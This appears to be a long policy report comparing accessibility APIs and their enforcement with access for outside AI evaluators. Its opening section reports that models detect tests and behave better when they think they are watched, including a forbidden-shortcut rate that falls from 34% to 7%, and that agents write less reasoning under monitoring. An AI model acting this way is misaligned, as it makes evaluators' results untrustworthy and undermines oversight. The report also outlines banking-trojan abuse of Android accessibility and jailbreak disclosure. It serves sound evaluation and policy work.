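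An AI model may do something similar without any instruction from its developer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee these systems are weakening. One problem is that models sometimes change their behaviour when they think someone is watching. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. The same report says OpenAI found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning text when told that a monitor is reading it. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that test awareness is also rising rapidly among Chinese models.

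A model that suspects a test may still behave as it normally would. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, from evaluation invariance, behaving the same way whether or not the model believes it is being tested. Evaluators mostly need to know about invariance, but cheema complains that Anthropic measured awareness in Mythos 5.2 and gave almost no estimate of how it changed the model's behaviour.

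A small experiment suggests that the change can be large. The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it into cheating. Adding one sentence, which said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, cut the rate to 7%. The same sentence lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. These figures are tentative because they come from a single task and a couple of days' work. They fit the earlier experiment on OpenAI's o3, in which removing thoughts about being tested made misbehaviour more common.

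An accurate interface does not remove this problem. If Fable 5.2 avoids a shortcut because it has recognised a test, the interface will correctly report that the model took no shortcut. The sampling calculation does not help either, because the developer has substituted nothing and *f* is zero. Accessibility testers have never had to deal with this, because a "Pay" button works the same way whether or not a tester is pressing it.

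Evaluators can reduce the problem by making tests look like ordinary use, which is easier with a customer account. They can also check the model's activations for signs that it has detected a test, or edit its reasoning text and see whether its behaviour changes. The most direct check is to compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of its behaviour with customers. Those records contain customers' private data and often their trade secrets, so developers have good reason to be careful about who sees them.

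## Protecting trade secrets and security while giving access

An accessibility API lets one program read another program's screen and press its buttons, abilities that would also be useful to a thief. On Android, assistive technology does this through the accessibility service, which any app can use once the phone's owner turns it on for that app. Heise's *Android 17* lists screen readers and switch-based input systems, which let people with limited movement operate a phone, among the intended uses. Password managers such as Bitwarden also use the service to find the fields they should fill in.

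### How banking malware used the screen reader's channel

A banking trojan is a malicious app that steals from the victim's bank account. It usually poses as something harmless, such as a parcel tracker, and asks the victim to switch on its accessibility service. A typical trojan then works like this:

1. Android notifies it whenever a new window opens, as it would notify a screen reader, so the trojan knows when the victim starts the banking app.
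2. The trojan covers the banking app with a fake login page, or reads what the victim types.
3. It reads the bank's one-time code from the screen.
4. It presses the buttons that transfer the money.

These steps don't need a flaw in the API, because a screen reader also has to read text, receive notices and press buttons. ThaiCERT's *Android 17 Enhances Security by Restricting Accessibility API Access* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, says the abuse is long-standing and lets malicious apps steal data and control devices remotely.

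Google could not remove these functions without disabling screen readers, so it limited which apps could use them. Android 13, released in 2022, required users to change an extra setting before they could turn on the accessibility service for an app from outside an app store. Malware authors got around this by installing their apps the way a store does. According to Heise, Android 16 lets developers flag sensitive parts of the screen so that only services that count as accessibility tools can see them.

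Android 16 also introduced Advanced Protection Mode, an optional setting that increases security but limits functions. The Hacker News' *Android Accessibility API Security* (2026) compares it to Apple's Lockdown Mode. In March 2026, Google extended the mode in Android 17 Beta 2. It now blocks apps that Android does not classify as accessibility tools from using the accessibility service, and revokes any permission the user gave them earlier.

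Screen readers keep working in this mode, so the people affected are those whose tools lack the right classification. Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps* lists automation tools, launchers and customisation apps among those that lose functions. Someone with a hand tremor who uses an automation app to replace ten taps with one would lose that shortcut. They could leave the mode off, but would then give up its other protections, such as the block on apps from unknown sources.

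Restrictions by individual apps can be worse, because each developer makes its own list of trusted services. Some banking apps refuse to run while an unrecognised accessibility service is on. An app that recognises TalkBack but not a less common screen reader shuts out everyone who uses the latter. It is unclear how many disabled customers have lost access this way.

Google's approach gives approved tools the full accessibility tree and keeps other apps out. This is better for blind users than removing sensitive text from the tree for everyone, but it makes the choice of which tools to approve very important. On Android, Google makes that choice, not the bank whose app is being read. In AI audits, the developer usually approves the people who will examine its own product.

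### What audit access could leak

*AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from NTIA, a US agency that advises on technology policy, names two main risks of giving outsiders access, apart from researchers' legal liability. Access could expose developers' trade secrets or weaken the controls that prevent misuse, and it could compromise the privacy of people whose data the evaluators see.

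**Extraction and copying.** There is good evidence for both fears. Researchers have worked out parts of closed models' structure from ordinary API queries, and have made language models repeat passages of their training data, including personal details. Training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers is a common technique. But paying customers can attempt all of this too, so an audit adds to the risk only where evaluators get things customers don't, such as token probabilities, full reasoning text or a version of the model without safety training.

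The evidence that evaluators would leak secrets to rivals is weaker. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI fear embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to competitors. No such leak appears to have become public, though companies began embedding evaluators only a few months ago. The companies' own researchers also take what they know with them when they change employers.

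**Theft from evaluators.** In a security update, the evaluator METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its API keys for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its public-facing systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive either time, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

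Some audits are hard to do without risking exposure of user data. For example, NTIA notes that a test for discrimination in lending might require personal data about loan applicants. Researchers usually reduce the risk by collecting less data and obscuring sensitive details before they store it.

The riskiest access can also be the most useful. NTIA quotes a comment in which ARC, the research group METR grew out of, said that evaluators of a dangerous model should be able to simulate what someone could do after stealing it.

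### Protective measures and their costs

| Measure | How it protects the developer | What it can cost the audit |
|---|---|---|
| On-site review | Documents and data stay in the building | Time, the evaluator's own tools, and the chance to recheck something later |
| Limits on notes and copying | Confidential details don't leave on a laptop | Exact figures, and a second opinion from a colleague |
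| Staff observers | Someone may notice improper copying | Candid conversations with employees |
| Remote queries | The weights never leave the data centre | Any test that the interface does not support |
| Secure hardware | The evaluator's program runs on secret data, and only agreed results come out | Freedom to follow up a surprise, since the parties must agree on the program beforehand |
| Vetting | People likely to leak don't get in | Critical evaluators, if the developer does the vetting |
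| Logging | Investigators can trace a leak | Secrecy about what the evaluator is looking for |

Remote queries, such as those the NDIF research service allows, probably offer the best protection at the lowest cost. GovAI, a research centre, suggested to NTIA that an API for researchers should have several tiers of access, based on how much the developer trusts each researcher.

Limits on the number of queries need more care. By the formula for random checks, an evaluator needs about 600 queries for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful answer that the model gives once in 200 attempts. Copying a model's abilities usually takes many thousands of answers, so a developer could allow 600 queries at little risk. For rarer failures, the evaluator might need as many queries as someone trying to copy the model, so the developer could watch for unusual patterns of queries instead of setting a low limit.

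A developer can learn what an evaluator suspects from a log of the evaluator's queries. An AI developer that read an evaluator's queries during an audit could prepare for them, as Meta did with the Japanese regulators' searches. To prevent this, an independent party could hold the log and open it only if someone suspected a leak.

Evaluators can do much of the security work themselves. In a February post on confidential information, METR (2026) described sorting what it knows into six levels of confidentiality. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on that evaluation can query the model or read its answers. New staff practise responding to awkward questions. Even confirming that METR has no access to a model counts as a slip, because people could work out by elimination which models it does have access to.

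These rules also have drawbacks. METR's other researchers can't check the transcripts for mistakes. Staff must base any comments about AI companies on public information, so the people who know most about a company's models can't warn the public informally between official reports.

Reuters reports that the companies were also discussing staff observers and a ban on working at two of them at the same time. A ban that applied only to individuals would do little harm if evaluation organisations had enough staff. A ban that applied to whole organisations would be much more damaging, because there are few of them. METR, for example, works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and would have to choose between them. Evaluators who know only one company would also find it harder to tell whether its safeguards are unusually weak.

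### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". But on 13 October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over publication.

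Stan (2026) writes in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, one of the two people said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that its established evaluators pick their own methods and decide what to publish. If a firm is new to its models, however, Anthropic reserves the right to review the report and approve it until the firm knows them better. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. Its usual practice is to cut confidential details, and an evaluator may tell readers if OpenAI has cut a great deal.

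Anthropic's rule for new firms is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. A newcomer may well misunderstand the data, but Anthropic could correct mistakes by commenting on a draft. The right to approve the report also lets Anthropic block a correct finding it dislikes. OpenAI's position fits its promise better, as long as it removes only details, not findings.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR two days after the Reuters story. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to the French news report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). The company can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

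Anthropic says it keeps some information private because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. These reasons deserve different weight, because the public would bear the harm if a report explained how to get round a model's safeguards, whereas a leaked training method would mostly hurt the company's profits. The two can overlap, since Anthropic also argues that disclosing its methods could help other AI developers move faster.

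A trade secret can also be evidence about risk. For example, a method that makes training much faster is a valuable secret, but knowing about it also helps an evaluator judge how soon a more dangerous model might arrive. A person who knew of the companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

### A test for restrictions

Suppose an internal test shows that a model can help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, and the developer wants to keep the details secret. The developer could let the evaluator read the result but forbid publication of the details, or it could withhold the result. Competitors learn nothing either way. But an evaluator who has read the result can warn the public that the model is dangerous, while one who hasn't may report that it is safe.

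A useful test is whether a restriction limits what the evaluator can copy or publish, or what the evaluator can learn. A developer should be able to limit copying and publication if it has a reasonable need for secrecy. To limit what the evaluator can learn, it should have to show that no rule about copying or publication would protect the secret well enough. Laws that let developers impose security protocols on auditors, as Illinois's does, need some such distinction, or a developer could refuse access and call the refusal a security measure.

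A restriction's effect on what the evaluator can learn matters more than its wording. A ban on notes prevents evaluators from comparing a thousand transcripts, which nobody can do from memory, even though it appears to limit only what leaves the room. A staff observer can make an employee keep quiet about a problem, even if the company withholds no documents.

Restrictions on what evaluators may disclose can also go too far. At a minimum, evaluators should be free to publish their conclusions, say that the developer made redactions, and say whether any conclusion depends on the redacted material. METR had all three rights in its assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

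That assessment passes most of the test. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR internal training data, time with researchers and scores for unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to.

What METR learned affected its conclusions. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report added that the company had plausibly exceeded that factor. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early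 warning threshold. People who read only the public version would have had less reason to suspect this.

METR had also criticised Anthropic earlier in the year. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, drew on non-public material and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

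But the public could not check much of METR's reasoning in November. Most of METR's team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Anthropic's redactions kept outsiders from narrowing that range. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Redactions do not always do so much harm. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Sato listed the redacted material in an online comment. It included longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances, and none of it had affected the conclusions.

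If the missing evidence matters, a second trusted reader could check it without publishing it. The UK House of Commons committee on business and science asked Anthropic for the unredacted report on 27 November. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December because the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. White accepted that withholding the material makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

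The committee's chair replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). The chair recognised the case for not publishing the material but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Anthropic's stated reason does not apply to this request, because a committee that keeps the report confidential would not speed up anyone's research. The company could reasonably ask how the committee would store the report and who would read it.

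## What evaluators can do when a developer does not cooperate

Anthropic gave METR evidence that it would not show the public, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, found no sign that xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral had let outsiders test the examined models before release. An evaluator who wants to study those models needs a way to get the information without the developer's help. Screen readers have relied on such fallbacks since the off-screen model, which reconstructed the screen from drawing commands.

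### Reading a screen without the application's help

The easiest fallback is to read text from the pixels on the screen. Optical character recognition (OCR) detects shapes that resemble letters, so it can find the word "Pay" on a hand-drawn button and give the screen reader its location. OCR works on any application, but the user learns only that the word is there. It could be a button, a heading or part of an advertisement. OCR finds nothing on a button that shows only a printer icon.

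Scripts written for one application are more reliable, because the author knows what each part of the screen does. They also cost much more, and early screen reader makers found that they break easily. Volunteers can share the work by labelling elements for each other. The largest such project, Social Accessibility, showed early promise but never made much difference to the web as a whole, according to *Screen Recognition* (Zhang, de Greef and colleagues, 2021).

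Image recognition takes a lot of work to develop, but it then works on applications its developers have never seen. Zhang and colleagues at Apple collected 77,637 screens from 4,068 iPhone apps. Forty workers drew a box around every visible element and labeled its type, such as text, icon or slider. The team trained a model on these examples to find the elements in a screenshot. Other software then reads the text, identifies 38 common kinds of icon, predicts which icons respond to a tap, and puts the elements in a sensible reading order. VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, uses the result instead of the app's own accessibility tree.

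On 5,002 screens from apps that were not in the training data, the model's mean average precision was 71.3%. This measure reflects both how many of the real elements a model detects and how many of its detections are correct. The score was 87.5% for text and over 90% for on-off switches, but only 27.4% for ticked check boxes, which the model often misclassified as icons. A customer might therefore not find out that the shop's gift-wrapping box was already ticked.

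Nine people with visual impairments tried the system, mostly on apps they already found hard to use. On a scale from 1 (not usable at all) to 5 (completely usable), their average rating rose from 2.08 with VoiceOver alone to 3.73 with Screen Recognition. One participant set a high score in a game that was previously unusable. The ratings may be somewhat generous, since the participants knew who had built the system and four of them worked for Apple, but the improvement is large.

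Some of the problems would remain even if the model found every element. In a book-reading app, Screen Recognition made the text readable, but the participant could not turn the page because that took a swipe from the edge that nothing on the screen indicated. In a social media app that already worked well, Screen Recognition was slower than VoiceOver alone because it read out details, such as the number of likes, that the app's developers had arranged the posts to let blind users skip. Zhang and colleagues conclude that app developers still produce the best results, because they understand their own content.

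Models have improved a lot since 2021. Screen Recognition might label a button "down arrow" and leave the user to work out that it moves an item down a list. A current general-purpose model can infer this from the rest of the screen, as AI agents that work from screen images have to do. But a screenshot still doesn't show a hidden swipe. Screen Recognition also ran on the phone itself, while large models usually run on a company's servers, so a blind person who uses one to read a bank statement has to send the statement to that company.

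### Overlays and the accessiBe case

An overlay is code that tries to repair a website's accessibility automatically when someone visits. The website's owner buys it, unlike Screen Recognition, which a blind person chooses to turn on. One of the best-known overlays, accessWidget, came from the New York company accessiBe. The law firm Fredrikson quotes an advertisement that promised compliance with US disability law and with WCAG, the main international web guidelines, "in 48 hours for only $490 per year".

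In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that accessiBe's claim that its accessWidget tool could make any website compliant was false, misleading or unsubstantiated. The FTC alleged that in several cases the tool had failed to fix basic elements such as menus, headings, tables and images. It also alleged that accessiBe had disguised its own promotion as independent reviews.

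AccessiBe settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The Federal Trade Commission's final order of April 2025 required the company to pay $1 million and bars it from claiming without evidence that its automated products can make any website compliant. Each future violation could cost it up to $51,744.

Buying the overlay did not protect website owners from lawsuits either. Fredrikson reports that scores of companies that used accessiBe have been sued over inaccessible websites.

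### What outsiders can learn about an AI system

For an AI evaluator, the nearest equivalent to reading pixels is testing a model through an ordinary customer account. This shows what the public gets, can prove that a failure exists, and allows comparisons between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the safety organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to estimate what it would cost an attacker to get past their safeguards. But an evaluator with only a customer account can learn little about why a model refused a request, and nothing about models that are not on sale.

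More queries make an evaluator's results more precise, but only for the kind of question the evaluator asked. According to the Future of Life Institute, even evaluators who worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta before a release had query limits, though these were higher than the limits for customers. An evaluator without the developer's cooperation has to pay the customer price and stay within the lower limits. As the lie-detection experiments showed, more queries often cannot replace access to a model's internals.

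Open-weight models avoid most of these limits. An evaluator can load the weights, read every activation and train the model further, and the developer cannot cut off access by closing an account. By mid-2026, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had released the weights of their most advanced models, while the other six companies in the index kept theirs private. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral argues that open models let independent people check what a few companies would otherwise decide in private. Mistral, which received the lowest score of the nine companies, also complains that the index penalises open-source efforts.

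Mistral is right that open weights make scrutiny possible, but someone still has to test the models. Findings from open models may not apply to closed ones, and evaluators can find out only by repeating the tests on the closed models.

Users can also donate their own conversations to evaluators, since many chatbots let them download these. The conversations come from real use, so they are helpful for studying models that behave differently when they detect a test. They can show that a harmful exchange took place, but not how common such exchanges are, because donors may differ from other users and may leave out anything embarrassing. The records also usually lack the system prompt and may contain private details about other people.

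Incidents can reveal how a company makes decisions, which querying its model would not show. The Future of Life Institute describes a 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people. Twelve OpenAI employees had reportedly flagged the suspect's ChatGPT conversations and recommended telling the police. OpenAI allegedly rejected the recommendation and only banned the account, and the suspect opened another.

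The causes of incidents are often harder to establish. Press reports suggested that Anthropic's Claude may have played a part in targeting a girls' school in Minab, Iran. When Stanford HAI published its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Anthropic had neither confirmed nor denied this, and a US military investigation was still under way. Incident counts are also difficult to interpret. The report notes that documented incidents are increasing, but this could partly reflect wider use of AI.

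Whistleblowers can reveal what a developer knew and when. But an employee may see only part of the company, and outsiders may be unable to check the employee's account without documents. Employees who speak out also take a personal risk. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but says Meta undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids criticism of the company. The institute also urges DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba to establish and publish whistleblowing policies.

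### The legal risk of testing without permission

To test how a chatbot handles a dangerous request, an evaluator usually has to make the request, which breaks most AI companies' rules. The most likely penalty is a suspended account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Without warning or explanation, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised.

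Some companies close so many accounts that they could easily shut out researchers by accident. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, though most were presumably unrelated to research.

In the United States, a developer could also sue. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil claims against people who access a computer without authorisation, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows claims against people who bypass technical protections on copyrighted work. It is unclear how these laws apply to someone who uses prompts to bypass a model's safeguards. But the risk is more than theoretical. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI tried to have the lawsuit dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

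Some tests could be crimes. In certain places it is illegal to knowingly generate some kinds of images, whatever the purpose. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has had a policy against charging people for good-faith security research. This policy does not necessarily cover all AI research, according to Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). Someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias, for example, is not looking for a security flaw. At a 2024 workshop, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council called for laws that explicitly protect such tests (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024).

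Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who tests its systems in good faith, would treat the tests as authorised access, and would waive any terms of service that forbid them. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend researchers' accounts, would offer a transparent appeal, and would restore accounts it had closed wrongly. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

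Criminals could pretend to be researchers, but Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal protection would depend on what someone did, which a court could examine afterwards. A person who obtained instructions for a weapon and never reported the flaw would not qualify. Protecting researchers' accounts is harder, because a company may have to decide whether to close an account before it knows who is using it. Longpre and colleagues propose that universities or other trusted organisations vouch for researchers and take responsibility for any misuse.

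The most important condition is that the company not be the only judge of good faith, since it might rule against a researcher who embarrassed it. Even then, a company's promise would not protect anyone from criminal prosecution.

### Which developers have adopted a safe harbour

OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal, though the scope remained unclear. Cohere allowed stress tests but made no explicit legal promise, according to a Knight First Amendment Institute post by the researchers who made the proposal. A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

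In January 2026, HackerOne launched the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise that any of its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). The statement exempts good-faith AI research from conflicting terms of service and rules out legal action, even against researchers who bypass technical protections. It covers only the adopting company's own systems and does not specifically promise to keep researchers' accounts open.

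Anthropic runs a bug bounty through HackerOne, but its May 2026 policy did not include the new promise. The policy excluded jailbreaks and other problems with model behaviour, although researchers could report these by email. Its own safe harbour protected researchers who acted in good faith "in our sole determination", wording of a kind that Longpre and colleagues had criticised two years earlier.

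Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that only OpenAI and Anthropic had any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. The table combines their account with the Future of Life Institute's account and the terms of a safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March.

| Developer | What outsiders could report in mid-2026 | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
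| Anthropic | Jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that help with cyberattacks; jailbreaks involving biological risks | Anyone can report the first kind, but the biological programme is private and requires a non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI | Some risks from agents; jailbreaks involving biological risks | The biological programme requires an application and a non-disclosure agreement |
| Google | Some kinds of abuse of its AI products | Excludes jailbreaks, which users can only flag inside the product |
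| Meta | Privacy and security flaws, such as ways to extract training data | Excludes jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Traditional security flaws | Excludes model behaviour, which people can report by email |

None of these programmes provides the full safe harbour, and companies differ in how seriously they take reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

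### Whether fallbacks let developers off

A good fallback helps people now, but it can make the proper solution seem less urgent. If Screen Recognition lets a blind customer struggle through a badly built checkout, the shop makes the sale and receives no complaint. Screen readers' workarounds slowed the adoption of UI Automation in much the same way. An AI developer could similarly refuse to share activations, arguing that anyone can test its model through the public API, and an understaffed regulator might accept that.

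However, holding back fallbacks to pressure developers would be unfair to blind users, who could lose access for years. It also might not work, because blind users seem to have little influence on developers, judging by the Android ratings.

Fallbacks can also add to the pressure on developers by revealing what they left out. Zhang and colleagues compared the elements their workers had marked with those in each app's accessibility tree. At least one element was missing from the tree on 59% of the screens, and 94% of the apps had at least one such screen. Some of the missing elements may have been decoration, but a test of the tree alone could not have found any of them. The researchers suggest using their method in tools for app developers. A regulator could use it to decide which apps to investigate.

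In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led the US government to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. Anthropic then opened its channel for cyber jailbreaks, which lets researchers publish their findings after agreeing the timing with the company. Its biological programme still forbids publication without the company's consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the biological risks do not appear less severe.

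Evidence from outsiders can also make developers more defensive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that people could later use a developer's record of known risks to sue it, so a developer may prefer not to answer a report. A law could remove this incentive by treating the developer as informed from the day it received the report, whether or not it replied.

A fallback is most likely to weaken a legal duty if the developer can use it to satisfy that duty. Accessibility overlays were attractive because they were sold as a way to do this. An audit law could accept fallback results as evidence against a developer but not as a substitute for access, because outside tests are much better at proving failures than at ruling them out. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *AI companies aren’t really using external evaluators*, argues that a failure to find dangerous abilities is stronger evidence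 if the evaluator had deeper access than users will get. Under such a law, a developer that wanted credit for a clean result would have to provide that deeper access.

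## How well accessibility duties have been enforced

A blind customer who can't finish a checkout may be able to complain, but what happens next depends on which law applies. Four laws in the United States and Europe matter most for software.

| Law | Who has the duty | What it requires of the accessibility API | Who can complain | What a violation can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act (US) | Federal agencies, as buyers and users of technology | A detailed list of information that assistive technology must be able to read | Any disabled person, first to the agency and then in court | A court order and legal fees |
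| Americans with Disabilities Act, or ADA (US) | Businesses open to the public | Nothing specific | Disabled customers, in court or to the Justice Department | For private suits, a court order and legal fees, plus damages under some state laws |
| Twenty-First Century Communications and Video Accessibility Act (US, 2010) | Companies that make or run email, messaging and internet calling products | Products must be accessible or work with assistive technology, if this is achievable | Anyone, to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Fines and orders to fix the product |
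| European Accessibility Act (EU, in force for products and services since June 2025) | Makers of computers and phones, and providers of services such as online shops and banking | Compatibility with assistive technology, which the standard EN 301 549 sets out in detail | Consumers and disability organisations, to national authorities or courts | Each country sets its own penalties |

### Section 508

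Section 508 requires federal agencies to give disabled employees and members of the public access to information comparable to everyone else's. It does not bind software companies. If a company sells an inaccessible program to an agency, the company may lose the contract, but it is the agency that has broken the law.

The technical rules are in the U.S. Access Board's *Revised 508 Standards and 255 Guidelines*. Their basic requirement is that software "shall interoperate with assistive technology". Platforms such as Windows must provide a documented accessibility API. The Board reasoned, in text reproduced by Corada, that without one, developers would give assistive technology inconsistent access. Applications must let assistive technology carry out the actions available on each element and follow the keyboard focus. A custom-drawn "Pay" button with no name or role would not comply.

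The rules allow several exceptions. An agency can claim an undue burden, or buy the product that "best meets" the standards if nothing on the market fully conforms. Eight agencies reported 979 "best meets" exceptions in force in 2025, but about half of agencies had no system for tracking them.

The rules took a long time to change. The U.S. Access Board says it published the original standards in December 2000, set up a committee in 2006 to help update them, and issued the revision in January 2017. The revised rules still refer to the 2008 edition of the WCAG web guidelines.

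Enforcement depends on complaints. The statute, reproduced in the Department of Labor's *Sec. 508. Electronic and information technology*, requires people to send them to the agency they are complaining about. They must do this before they can go to court, according to the American Foundation for the Blind. In one case before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, a Department of Agriculture employee had complained about inaccessible software in January 2015, and her complaint was still unresolved when she sued in February 2019.

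The Justice Department is supposed to report on compliance every two years. It issued no report between 2012 and early 2023, according to ITIF's *DOJ Finally Releasing a Report on Federal Website Accessibility* (2023). By then, Congress had ordered a separate annual assessment from the General Services Administration (GSA). The department now uses GSA's data to meet its own reporting duty, according to its *Appendix D* (2024).

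GSA's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report* gives the latest figures. Agencies averaged 1.96 out of 5 for conformance, and only 37% of their most-viewed public web pages fully met the standards. Failure to meet "Name, Role, Value", the web requirement that most directly concerns the accessibility tree, was among the five most common faults on their most-viewed web pages.

GSA also asked about everything agencies had tested in the past year:

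| Type of technology | Share tested | Share of tested items that fully conformed |
|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | 37% | 72% |
| Internal web pages | 53% | 65% |
| Electronic documents | 25% | 38% |
| Software | 5% | 47% |
| Hardware | 4% | 83% |

These figures come from the agencies themselves, and 43 agencies did not respond. Agencies that tested more of their technology tended to report lower conformance, so a high score may only mean that an agency tested its best products. Low scores are ambiguous too, since some agencies got zero because they had no resources to test anything. GovExec (2025) reported that accessibility had declined across government in the previous year, but GSA warns against comparing the 2025 percentages with earlier ones.

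When buying technology, 48% of agencies almost always put accessibility requirements in their requests for bids, but only 30% almost always check what the vendor delivers. Agencies with better testing and repair practices had meaningfully better conformance, but those with better purchasing practices did not. Agencies also complained that vendors' conformance reports were often unreliable.

About 70% of agencies set no deadlines for repairs. Those that did usually met them, which GSA takes as evidence that management is a bigger obstacle than technical difficulty. That may be right, but agencies with enough staff to make repairs may also be more willing to set deadlines.

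Complaints reveal very little of the problem, because most people who run into a barrier evidently never file one. In one year, 15 agencies received a total of 136 complaints, 81 of them at a single agency, though agencies own an estimated 1.7 million public web pages.

### Private suits under the Americans with Disabilities Act

Congress passed the ADA in 1990, before most businesses had websites. The Justice Department's rules for private businesses still contain no technical standard for websites, according to Business Law Today's *Digital Accessibility Under Title III of the ADA*. Courts have had to decide which websites the law covers and what it requires of them.

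The National Federation of the Blind sued the retailer Target in 2006 because blind customers could not complete a purchase on its website without a mouse. A federal judge in California let the case continue only where the website's barriers kept people from enjoying Target's physical stores. Target settled in 2008, agreeing to repair the site, pay $6 million in damages to blind Californians and let the Federation monitor it for three years.

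Domino's fought for longer. Guillermo Robles, who is blind, sued the company in 2016 because he could not order a pizza through its website or app with a screen reader. Domino's argued that it was unfair to hold a business to a standard the government had never set. An appeals court rejected that argument in 2019, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In 2021 a judge ordered Domino's to make its website comply with WCAG and awarded Robles $4,000 under California law. The parties settled in June 2022 on terms that are not public, according to BOIA's *Even Successful Web Accessibility Lawsuit Defenses Carry a Cost*.

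Such suits are now common. Launey and Vu (2026), of Seyfarth Shaw, a law firm that defends businesses, counted 3,117 website accessibility suits in federal courts in 2025, 27% more than in 2024 and nearly four times the 2017 figure. UsableNet, which sells accessibility services, gives a similar federal total of 3,195 in its *2025 Year-End Digital Accessibility Lawsuit Report*, plus 1,919 suits in the state courts of New York and California. But it reports a slight fall in federal suits from 2024. The two organisations evidently counted earlier years differently, so the size of the 2025 increase is uncertain.

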